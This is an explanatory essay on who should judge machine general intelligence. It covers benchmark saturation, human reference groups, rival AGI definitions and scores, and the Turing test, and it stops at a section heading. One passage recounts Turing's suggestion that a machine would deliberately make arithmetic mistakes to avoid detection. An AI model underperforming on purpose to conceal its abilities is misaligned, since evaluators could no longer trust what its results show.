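# Who should judge whether a machine is generally intelligent: people, machines or both

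## What it takes to assess a machine's intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with abilities about as broad as a person's, unlike a program that only plays chess or sorts photographs. Researchers have not agreed on a test for AGI or on a definition. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that they also dispute what "intelligence" and "generality" mean. This disagreement matters more now because some people claimed in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and somebody has to decide whether they are right. People, machines or both could make that decision, and the best choice depends on what an assessment involves.

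Most of the systems being assessed are language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict the next words and can use this skill to answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. During a test, a model usually runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, memory and any tools. The same model can score differently in two harnesses, so a score describes the model and harness together.

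Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The scoring rule relies on a ground truth, the answer or outcome that shows whether a judge's decision was correct. The ground truth for a sum is the right total, while for a photograph of a bird it is usually a label that a person wrote.

Benchmarks can also become saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for a benchmark that no longer reliably separates the best models because their scores have bunched together near the highest score any model has reached. The paper's saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical noise in their scores. If R is the gap divided by its standard error, the index is exp(−R²), which ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the best model gets 90% of 10,000 questions right and the fifth-best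 gets 88%. By design, the method replaces the number of questions with its square root, here 100, to reduce the influence of test size. The standard error of the gap is then about 4.4 percentage points and the index is about 0.8, which counts as high saturation. If the fifth-best model scored 80% instead, the index would be about 0.02.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 text benchmarks in the study showed high or very high saturation. The exact count deserves some caution because fewer than a quarter of them stayed in the same band when Akhtar and colleagues replaced the square root with other settings. The benchmarks' ranking changed little.

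### The judge and the human reference

That calculation does not use human performance. Five models can all beat the average person and still differ clearly from one another. This is easy to miss because people usually play two parts in a test of machine intelligence: the judge, who decides how a system did, and the human reference, the person or group whose performance the system is compared with.

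In the Turing test, the best-known test of machine intelligence, people serve as both the judge and the reference for comparison. A human judge exchanges messages with a computer and a person and has to tell which is which. *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) sorts the test's many variants by who fills each role, which shows that a test can use people in one role without using them in the other. On CIFAR-10, an image-recognition benchmark, a program counts the correct answers, but charts of the results include a line for average human accuracy, so the judge is a machine and the reference is human. When a reader decides whether a computer-written caption fits a picture, the judge is human and there is no human performance to compare with.

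A poor judge gives the wrong mark, but even a correct mark is misleading when it is compared with a poor reference. "Human level" is often a poor reference because it depends on which humans took the test. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that AI researchers tend to compare their systems with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online crowd workers.

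Romero and colleagues still use people as the standard, but they recalibrate it. They rate a question's difficulty by the share p of the world's population that would answer it correctly, and set its level at −log(p) to some base. With base 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world, so this human standard depends partly on a machine. A language model estimates p from the results of people who did take a test, such as schoolchildren in the international PISA study, and a description of who they were. Romero and colleagues report low errors when the best version of this method predicted a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, but that check does not cover the step from the sample to the whole world.

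### The steps of an assessment

Someone might claim, for example, that a system translates poetry as well as a person does. An assessor first has to define the claim by specifying the source language, the sort of poetry and the person used for comparison. Next the assessor questions the system to get a sense of what it can do and where it seems weak, then gives it a selection of poems to translate. Somebody has to mark the translations, and somebody should check the marker, perhaps by asking a second expert to mark a sample without seeing the first marks. Finally, somebody has to judge the original claim, which takes more than adding up marks because the poems are only a sample of what the claim covers. A person or a machine could do any of these jobs, and there is no reason why the same one should do them all.

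Choices at one step in an assessment affect the others. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run any tests, because the definition limits what they can conclude. It also warns that deciding to automate the marking can change the definition. Evaluators will drift towards measuring whatever a program can mark. With a translated poem, they might count the words it shares with a published version instead of judging whether the translation is any good.

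The network's safeguard is to compare automated marks with human judgements on a representative sample, so even a guide to automated testing relies on people to check the automated marker. It is uncertain whether these human checks will keep working, and consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which NIST, the US standards institute, invited comments on a draft guide until the end of March 2026.

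### The cognitive-judge problem

Setting tasks and marking answers both take thought, and people who design tests tend to forget how much. Hernández-Orallo calls this oversight the cognitive-judge problem. He separates producing a task, solving it, and verifying the answer. Computer scientists have long distinguished solving from verifying. For the class of problems called NP, a program can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a quick general way to find one. Hernández-Orallo adds producing the problem, and points out that any of the three can be the hardest.

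Several of his examples show how differently the work can fall:

| Task | Producing it | Solving it | Verifying the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive 1,000 steps in a randomly generated block world | No thought needed | Can be hard | No thought needed: the agent is alive or it is not |
| Escape a small but difficult maze | Hard | Hard | Easy: the robot is out |
| Prove a challenging new theorem | Hard: someone has to think of the conjecture | Hard | Easier than producing or solving |
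| Translate a poetic passage | Easy: pick a passage | Hard | Hard |
| Find the best route for a trip | Easy: name a destination | Hard | Hard: the marker must weigh many other routes |
| Continue a newly written poem | Takes effort: someone must write the opening | Hard | Hard |

Designing a small maze that is still difficult takes ingenuity, but a sensor at the exit can reliably mark any number of robots. With poetic translation, the marking is the harder part. Anyone can pick a sonnet, but judging the translation takes a reader with a command of both languages and an ear for verse, and two such readers may disagree. Simple metrics tend to do badly on tasks like this, so people usually do the marking. Hernández-Orallo lists the drawbacks of human marking as subjectivity, bias, poor reliability, and a limit on how much people can mark. He expects all of these to get worse as the tasks grow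 more complex.

His list of easily verified tasks includes testing a cancer-screening system on a borderline patient. The marker only has to wait and see how the patient's health develops, which takes almost no thought. But the wait can take years, and by then the developers will probably have replaced the system, so the result can come too late to help in judging a current machine.

Each time machines master a benchmark, researchers face the difficult job of thinking of tasks that machines cannot yet do. They replaced the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD 1.1 with the harder SQuAD 2.0, for example, and the language benchmark GLUE with SuperGLUE. Hernández-Orallo asks whether anyone can still come up with a chess position that a computer cannot solve, or an easy sentence that a computer mistranslates. He suspects that people are running out of such tasks. In the saturation study, benchmarks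 that experts had put together were less saturated than others of comparable age. This suggests that skilled human effort can still delay saturation somewhat, although Akhtar and colleagues caution that the age of the benchmarks complicates the comparison. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

### Four ways of going beyond human performance

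Hernández-Orallo distinguishes four situations in which a system reaches the human level on a task and then improves. In two of them, the higher score means little.

He calls the most restrictive situation "ceiling", where the human level is the goal and cannot be exceeded. The Turing test belongs here, since a machine cannot be harder to tell from a person than another person is. Image recognition has a milder form of the same problem when people wrote the labels used as ground truth. A system can then beat the average person only because the average person sometimes disagrees with the people who wrote the labels.

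In a "projectional" task, scores keep rising but lose their meaning. One program reached the maximum score of 999,990 in the video game Pac-Man, against estimates of about 15,693 points for average human play and 266,330 for the best. Its score was nearly four times the best human score and about 64 times the average, but neither ratio measures ability, because the game's designers chose the points arbitrarily.

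A "transitional" task starts at a level people can manage and gets harder in a controlled way until it exceeds human ability. For example, researchers can add known amounts of blur or visual noise to photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. They can then measure how much distortion a system can handle, even after people can no longer recognize the images.

The fourth situation, "universal", uses no human level as a reference. Hernández-Orallo's example is the diagnosis of brain cancer. Whether a patient develops cancer within, say, five years does not depend on what any doctor predicted. If researchers can also work out what makes some cases harder than others, they can compare how doctors and machines perform at each level of difficulty, without treating either as the standard.

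AGI fits awkwardly into this scheme. If it is defined as having abilities about as broad as a person's, humans remain the reference even when a machine is the judge. A definition based on separate abilities, each with its own scale of difficulty, would be closer to the universal end. But it would need tasks that no human can solve, and a person or machine would have to invent them, which raises the cognitive-judge problem again in its hardest form.

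### The case for replacing people in both roles

Hernández-Orallo concludes that machines should replace people both as references and as judges. He argues that assessors could not otherwise have real measuring instruments, with absolute scales and no ceiling. He uses self-driving cars to argue against human references, since it would be absurd to aim for an average person's driving when engineers can aim directly for fewer accidents and less pollution. He also argues against human judges, because training improves people only up to a plateau set by their mental resources, motivation and ability, and a machine could go past it. He proposes judges that adapt their questions to the system under test and keep learning as they do so.

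Hernández-Orallo was proposing how testing ought to develop, and he admitted that work on such adaptive tests had barely begun. Much of his support came from an analogy with generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces imitations, such as fake photographs, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Each improves by competing with the other, so the judge keeps pace with the imitator. This works because the people who run the training know which photographs are real and can correct the discriminator whenever it makes a mistake. An assessor of AGI has no comparable set of right answers. Hernández-Orallo notes that, for conversational programs, researchers still used human ratings as the ground truth even though an automatic measure tracked those ratings fairly well.

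He later co-authored the 2026 proposal to recalibrate human scales, in which Romero and colleagues say outright that they do not oppose using people as a reference. In the same year he was the first-named author of an article in *Science*. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a news page from the University of Cambridge, the article rejects the idea of a single scale leading up to human level, in favour of assessing whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. The two positions are compatible if human performance is useful for describing a machine but not as a target for it to reach.

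The case for machine judges depends on evidence that machines can produce better tasks than people can and verify answers that people cannot. Hernández-Orallo thinks a judge may not need to match the system it judges, much as a listener who plays no instrument can recognise a fine musician. But he leaves open how intelligent the judge must be.

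## Deciding what would count as AGI

Judges can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. In 2023, a research team claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in a leading language model. Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that people largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. More test results alone could not have settled that disagreement.

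Any judge, human or machine, who declares that a system is or is not AGI has used a definition of AGI, even if they never stated it. Setting that definition before testing is especially important here, because a judge who chooses the tasks after seeing what a system does well can make almost any system pass.

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare the short definitions of AGI that three companies have published. OpenAI's definition compares machines with humans on "most economically valuable work", Google's on "most cognitive tasks" and Microsoft's on "all tasks". A system could meet OpenAI's definition and fail Microsoft's, and none of the companies specifies which humans it means. Fletcher and Khan call these definitions political instruments, because a company's wording affects what outsiders measure and which problems the company can put off.

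### What the main definitions measure

OpenAI's definition comes from its charter, a 2018 statement of the company's aims, and is based on economic output. A judge applying it would need evidence about jobs, such as whether employers free to choose would take the system over a person. Fletcher and Khan describe a way to find out suggested by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In his "Economic Turing Test", an AI agent does a job and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, had arrived once AI could pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by the money they involve.

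An economic definition measures the effect on work, which is what many people care about most. But Aguilera Briones points out that a company may replace a worker with a machine because the machine is cheap, even if it cannot match the worker's thinking, and that some human abilities have no labour market. If a definition also requires the machine to cost less than a worker, a machine that failed could later pass just because wages rose.

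In *Levels of AGI* (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rate a system on two scales: how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. A chess program can be superhuman on the first scale and very narrow on the second. For general systems, the levels run from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". A competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and the researchers consider this level the best fit for most earlier ideas of AGI. Todd says in *Do we already have AGI?* that they still placed the best systems at "emerging" in a 2025 update. The researchers described what a suitable set of tests would need but did not supply one, so a judge who uses the levels has to choose the tasks.

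*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the tasks a system must do to count as AGI. It defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its account of human abilities is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. They sorted these groups into broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing, and narrower ones within them. The definition uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and counts a system as AGI if it scores 100%.

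| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

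Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI leaves out physical skills, and they stress that it is a specification of tasks, not an automatic test. Anyone can check by hand whether a system can do the tasks, so the definition relies on human judges. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30 points higher under this definition than its predecessor, but none of the gain came from long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what it learns.

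The published scores stop at GPT-5. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues showed only the two models in the table, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the same scores. Todd expected GPT-5.4, which came out in 2026, to score higher with a suitable harness, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100% in every ability.

A low score in a named ability may depend partly on how that ability is tested. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that a range of models scored at or above the 98th percentile of people on working memory, using adapted parts of the WAIS-IV, a standard intelligence test for adults. GPT-5 got only 4 points out of 10 for working memory on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The difference may partly reflect which models took each test, but the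 tests also cover different things. The working-memory part of the WAIS-IV mostly has people repeat and rearrange numbers and letters, while Hendrycks and colleagues include pictures, sounds and long videos. On perceptual reasoning, where people work with shapes and patterns, the models that took the WAIS-IV scored below the 1st percentile.

Another difficulty is that psychologists arrived at these groupings by testing people. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory helps ensure that a set of tests covers more than one kind of task, but that using it does not show that abilities go together in machines as they do in people. A person who reads well can usually also remember a conversation from the day before, whereas GPT-5 has full marks for reading and none for storing new memories.

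François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring performance at all. He argues that developers can get high performance on a task by using enough training data, so a judge learns little from it about how the system would cope with something new. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. In his ARC-AGI puzzles, the test-taker sees a few examples of one pattern of coloured squares changing into another, then has to work out the rule and apply it. People find these puzzles easy. According to Aguilera Briones, the best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set from the second version. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 2026 model GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the third version, which uses interactive environments. Newer models have since done far better.

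Chollet's definition rules out success that comes only from having seen similar questions before, provided the puzzles are new to the system. But a system might become very good at this kind of puzzle and remain poor at learning a language or a trade. His defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a failure shows a real gap. This is a reasonable defence, but it does not establish what a success would show. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined intelligence more abstractly in 2007, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

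Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a framework similar to the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. It lists ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. The paper proposes testing a system on private tasks for each faculty, giving the same tasks under the same conditions to a large sample of people, and calculating what percentage of them the system beats. It does not combine the ten results into a total score. A system that falls below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, and one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the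 sample.

The two lists differ on what belongs to intelligence. Speed makes up a tenth of the score for Hendrycks and colleagues, and GPT-5 lost seven points on it. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties and would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and networks. They count social cognition as a faculty of its own, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues include only one part of it, working out what others are thinking, under reasoning. For the human comparison, Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. That is a lower bar than the well-educated adult Hendrycks and colleagues use, and much lower than the skilled adults of *Levels of AGI*.

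Burnell and colleagues have not yet scored a real system, and the profiles in their paper are hypothetical. They found too few good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and also launched a public competition to build the missing tests.

### One profile under several definitions

Whether GPT-5's scores in the table qualify it as AGI depends heavily on the definition. Suppose a judge defines AGI as a system that matches a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 9 out of 10 for general knowledge. Those three areas cover many cognitive tasks, so GPT-5 would count as AGI.

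A second judge also compares GPT-5 with a well-educated adult but uses the rule that Hendrycks and colleagues set, which requires all ten abilities. GPT-5 scores 57% and fails. It would fail even with full marks in the other nine abilities, because its zero for storing memories limits the total to 90%. The two judges have the same facts and disagree only about whether strength in many abilities is enough.

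A third judge might think that 57% is too generous. Adding up the scores gives 90% both to a system with 9 points in every ability and to one with full marks in nine abilities but no lasting memory, although the second would be useless for many jobs. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore penalises uneven profiles. Its plain average for GPT-5 is 58%, about the same as the original total, but the penalty lowers this to 24%. A stricter method, multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero.

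This profile is not enough to judge GPT-5 by some definitions. It contains no evidence about whether GPT-5 can do most paid work, so a judge using OpenAI's charter would need other evidence. Chollet would want to know how much training went into the 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning. Under the framework of Burnell and colleagues, GPT-5's lack of long-term memory would probably put it below the human median for memory or learning, but someone would have to run their tests to be sure.

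Under the strict rule, a well-educated adult who has been blind from birth would fall short of 100%, losing the 10 points for visual processing and some of those for working memory. Yet hardly anyone would say that this person lacks general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the rule for machines, and a defender could say that a person has grounds besides the score for being considered generally intelligent, while a machine does not. But then the score is not measuring quite the same thing in people and machines.

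### Marking the definitions themselves

Aguilera Briones has tried to assess definitions in a more orderly way. His framework, DAF-AGI, does not say which definition is true. It rates how well each would work as a public standard, one that independent people could use to decide whether a system had qualified. He gives each definition a mark of low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the result;
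- whether a system has to show breadth across areas fixed in advance, or cope with conditions for which it was not prepared;
- whether the definition states clearly if a system must set its own goals;
- whether it specifies the standard of comparison, such as which humans;
- whether the rule keeps its meaning over time, so that nobody can change it after seeing the results.

He does not add up the marks, because a total would hide the disagreements he wants to expose. A separate audit, also without a score, records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, who can check it and who can change the rule.

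| What the definition measures | Can be tested | Breadth | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance than humans on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic output (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Depth and breadth (*Levels of AGI*) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
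| Efficiency in learning skills (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones then tested the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can succeed under the first definition if everyone accepts the choice of tasks. It fails under the psychometric definition, and Chollet's puzzles do not support it either. *Levels of AGI* puts the systems at "emerging", and the economic definition gives no result without evidence about jobs. He concludes that nobody can publicly decide whether the claim is true or false until its supporters say which definition they are using. The claim sounds strong because the phrase "a well-educated adult" comes from a definition that requires all-round ability, but the claim itself requires only success on many separate tasks.

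This diagnosis is convincing, and the GPT-5 example supports it, but the marks deserve less weight. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, grouped them, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring. He says this makes the exercise a plausibility argument, not a validation, and that nobody knows whether other people would give the same marks. He also wrote the strong claim, as a summary of arguments from 2023 to 2025, and the definition that did worst in the table is his reconstruction, not one that a particular person published. A defender of that view could write a more precise version that specifies the tasks and the humans used for comparison, and it would probably get better marks. The evidence about the systems dates from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts do not apply to the models of autumn 2026.

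The audit may be the most useful part. A company that writes the definition, sells the system and announces the result has an interest in the verdict. OpenAI was in this position when its commercial agreement with Microsoft depended partly on a declaration of AGI. Aguilera Briones acknowledges an interest of his own, since his career would benefit if governments adopted his framework.

### Already here, not yet, or never

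People who say that AGI already exists usually judge it by breadth of ability. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made the best-known recent case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*. The four work at the University of California San Diego, in fields that include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. In the university's account of the article, Johnson presents it as an answer to the question Alan Turing asked in 1950 and adds that the future Turing imagined "is here". *Turing cycles* (2026) summarises their argument as the claim that Turing would have been satisfied with today's systems, which can do many of the clever things people do and are not limited to one kind of problem.

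*Turing cycles*, a reply to the article, objects that Chen and colleagues use "general intelligence" and "AGI" interchangeably. The objection matters because many people use "AGI" for something more demanding than general intelligence. A system could be generally intelligent because it handles an open-ended range of problems, and still fall well short of human level at some of them.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, accepts this distinction and still thinks AGI is here. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he treats generality and level as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general although they could barely put a sentence together. In his view, AGI arrived with language, because there is no fixed limit to what people can ask a language model to do. This view is consistent, but it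 makes AGI a much smaller achievement than most people take it to be. Knowing that a system is AGI would also be of very little help in deciding what to trust it to do.

Todd argues that AGI has not arrived because the best systems still have large gaps in their abilities. Early in 2026 he listed things at which they were still worse than almost all humans, including running a project for more than a couple of days, getting around visually and learning from experience over long periods. He thinks the right comparison is with people skilled at a task, because employers do not hire people at random. Some of his evidence will not last. For instance, he mentions that models could not beat children at the video game Pokémon, and a newer model may close any such gap. But his argument about definitions does not depend on these examples. A system with any large gap that most people do not have fails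 the definitions he considers most prominent, however well it performs elsewhere.

Defenders of today's models sometimes reply that the intelligence is already there and only needs a better harness. Todd answers that if nobody has built the harness yet, nobody has built AGI. Burnell and colleagues would also judge the whole system, including its tools, but they note that a test of historical knowledge no longer measures memory if the system can search the internet, and that judging the whole system is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. At a minimum, they would give the people in the comparison the same tools.

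Chen and Todd therefore disagree partly about facts and partly about whether one serious weakness should disqualify a system that is strong almost everywhere else. Results from new models can settle the factual disagreement but not the one about disqualification, although that may become irrelevant if the weaknesses disappear.

Others conclude that the term is too vague to be worth arguing about. Aguilera Briones describes a position on which people disagree about AGI because they value different abilities and want different futures, so evidence cannot settle the disagreement. Fletcher and Khan would treat AGI as a contested area of research rather than a milestone that the "winning" company gets to declare. Todd thinks the term does mean something, but would prefer more precise ones where possible, such as an AI that can automate all the coding in an AI company, or one that can do most remote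 work for the same cost as a skilled person. These are easier to test, and governments and employers can use them to work out what to prepare for.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, answers the complaint about vagueness by arguing that a clear target becomes vaguer as one gets close to it. A traveller 200 miles from London knows where the city is, but on the outskirts it is hard to say which street is the first one in London. The history of the definitions fits this well. A chess program failed all of them, so nobody had to choose between them to see that it was not AGI. The choice began to matter only when systems like GPT-5 met some definitions and failed others. If Irving is right, the present confusion is a sign that machines have come close to AGI, and the term was good enough for its earlier purpose. But his reply does not help a judge who has to give a verdict now, while the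 definitions conflict.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that machines will never qualify as AGI. Their premise is that a computer can only run a mathematical model. They say human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely a living body in a changing natural and social environment, and that mathematics can model such systems only in part. They conclude that no program will ever reproduce the behaviour of the whole system.

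The argument centres on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, watching one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gambling example to show what happens otherwise. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who starts with £100, wins once and loses once ends up with £100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = £90. Over time a typical player loses about 5% a round, because √0.9 is about 0.95, so the average across players is a poor basis for advising one of them.

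The usual guarantee that a machine learning system will work on new cases assumes that those cases come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations outside that distribution, and that success in training therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will work in the future.

Landgrebe and Smith consider two theoretical objections. The first relies on a proof that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. They answer that the proof shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training would find it, and that the objection assumes a fixed function, while human behaviour keeps changing. The second is that the brain is a physical system, and a computer could in principle simulate any physical system. They answer that this principle is a conjecture, and that nobody could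 obtain the equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles.

These answers rebut the two objections better than they prove that AGI is impossible. A machine may still succeed without a guarantee that it will. People, too, learn from a limited past and act in a changing world, and they manage well enough to count as intelligent. The argument also assumes that a machine must model the human mind to match its abilities. Burnell and colleagues reject this assumption by defining faculties by what a system accomplishes rather than how, so a system could meet their definition without a complete model of the brain.

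Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence from benchmarks. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems and signs that models had seen some solutions in training. This is a good reason to distrust high scores. But some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which would make models look worse than they are, and bad tests cannot establish whether a machine has an ability.

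### Whether a machine could settle the definition

A machine could apply most of these rules more consistently than a person. Once someone has entered GPT-5's ten scores, a program will calculate 57% every time, and it can also show how much the result depends on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to prioritize breadth. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics made up half of the total, and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 68%. The program can calculate both figures, but it can't work out from the scores how much long-term memory should count.

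Perhaps judges could use data to find out what general intelligence is in machines, as psychologists hoped to do with people. If models that did well on one benchmark did well on all of them, a single number would capture most of the differences between models, and a judge might reasonably call that number general ability. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for such a number in the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. According to figures in *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, one number accounted for 92% of the variation on a set of four benchmarks in 2023 and 2024, and 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering.

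Only 22 of Krakauer's models had results on all four benchmarks, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The choice of benchmarks limits the result even more. One tests knowledge, two test mathematics and one tests programming, but none was designed to test hearing, long-term memory or social interaction. A statistical method can find the pattern in a set of test results. However, that pattern changed when the models changed, and people had already chosen which abilities to test.

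The right definition also depends on its purpose. Aguilera Briones designed his criteria for public verdicts, and he accepts that other purposes would need different ones. A forecaster wants a definition that tracks measurable trends. A safety regulator wants an early warning and will accept some false alarms, while an investor whose contract depends on the verdict may lose a lot of money from one. Choosing between these purposes is a value judgment about whose mistakes matter most.

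Machines can do more of the judging once people have chosen its purpose. If a government wants a score that predicts which jobs AI will take over, researchers can compare several scores with what later happens to employment, and a program can find the one that predicts best. They would need this check because a test's name doesn't guarantee what its scores predict. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* cites a study that ranked language models by their scores on psychological questionnaires designed for people. The ranking did not match how the models behaved on corresponding tasks, and models that scored as more sexist or racist on the questionnaires tended to behave less so on the tasks.

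Aguilera Briones chose not to build an automatic scorer for definitions because it would hide the value choices he wanted to make explicit. The same objection applies to asking a language model which definition of AGI is best. The model would probably give a fluent answer with reasons, but that answer would depend on its training text and its developer's training methods, and the developer may stand to gain from the verdict. Another company's model might give a different answer, and there is no ground truth for checking either answer.

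## Judging by conversation: how well people do

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing took up the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define "machine" or "think". Relying on the words' ordinary use would mean settling the question by opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He instead proposed a game in which a person judges a machine by exchanging messages with it.

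### The imitation game

Turing first described the game without a machine. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator and answer questions in typed messages, so that their voices do not give them away. The interrogator has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

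Taken literally, this requires the machine to fool the interrogator about as often as men do. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads Turing this way, according to *Intelligence is not deception* (Pantsar, 2025). Most researchers now use the simpler version, in which the judge has to tell a machine from a person and only the machine has to pretend.

Turing liked the game because it leaves out bodies and voices and lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum 34,957 + 70,764. The answer to the sum, given after about 30 seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not mention the error, but he later says that a machine playing the game would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise expose it.

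Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He set no pass mark, as *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out, but people have often treated his forecast as one, so that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges.

Turing accepted that a machine could think and still lose the imitation game, because its thinking might be very different from a person's. He replied only that this objection would not matter if some machine did play well. He also left the nature of consciousness open. He argued that nobody can observe another person's thoughts directly, and that people rely instead on the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

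Turing compared the game without its second player to an oral examination, which shows whether students understand something or have only memorised it. His imaginary examiner asks a machine that has written the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine answers that this would not scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Each question depends on the previous answer, so memorised answers soon stop helping. A benchmark with fixed questions does not allow such follow-ups, which is a good reason to use a human judge, provided that the judge asks them.

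### Two explanations for a pass

When a machine passes the Turing test, the score alone does not show whether the machine is a good imitator or the judge is bad at spotting machines. A judge who tosses a coin will mistake the machine for the human in about half of all games, however good the machine is.

The chatbot Eugene Goostman shows that passing a conversation test can be weak evidence of intelligence. In 2014 it convinced 33% of the judges at an event at the Royal Society in London that it was human, according to *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025). Newspapers reported this as a pass. Goostman claimed to be a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its odd answers. Pantsar notes that AI researchers reacted coolly, and few people took the result as evidence of intelligence.

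Language models have since made the test much harder for judges. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first ran trials in which each judge talked to either a person or a machine and had to say which it was. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges took the best version of GPT-4 for a human in 50% of games, and real people in 66%. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), which had 500 participants and five-minute conversations, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time.

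A figure like 54% is hard to interpret on its own. Judges who couldn't tell people from machines would give every machine 100% if they called everyone human, and zero if they called no one human. It is more informative to compare how often judges call people human with how often they call machines human. In the 2023 trial the gap was 16 percentage points, so the judges could tell GPT-4 from a person to some extent.

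### The three-party trials

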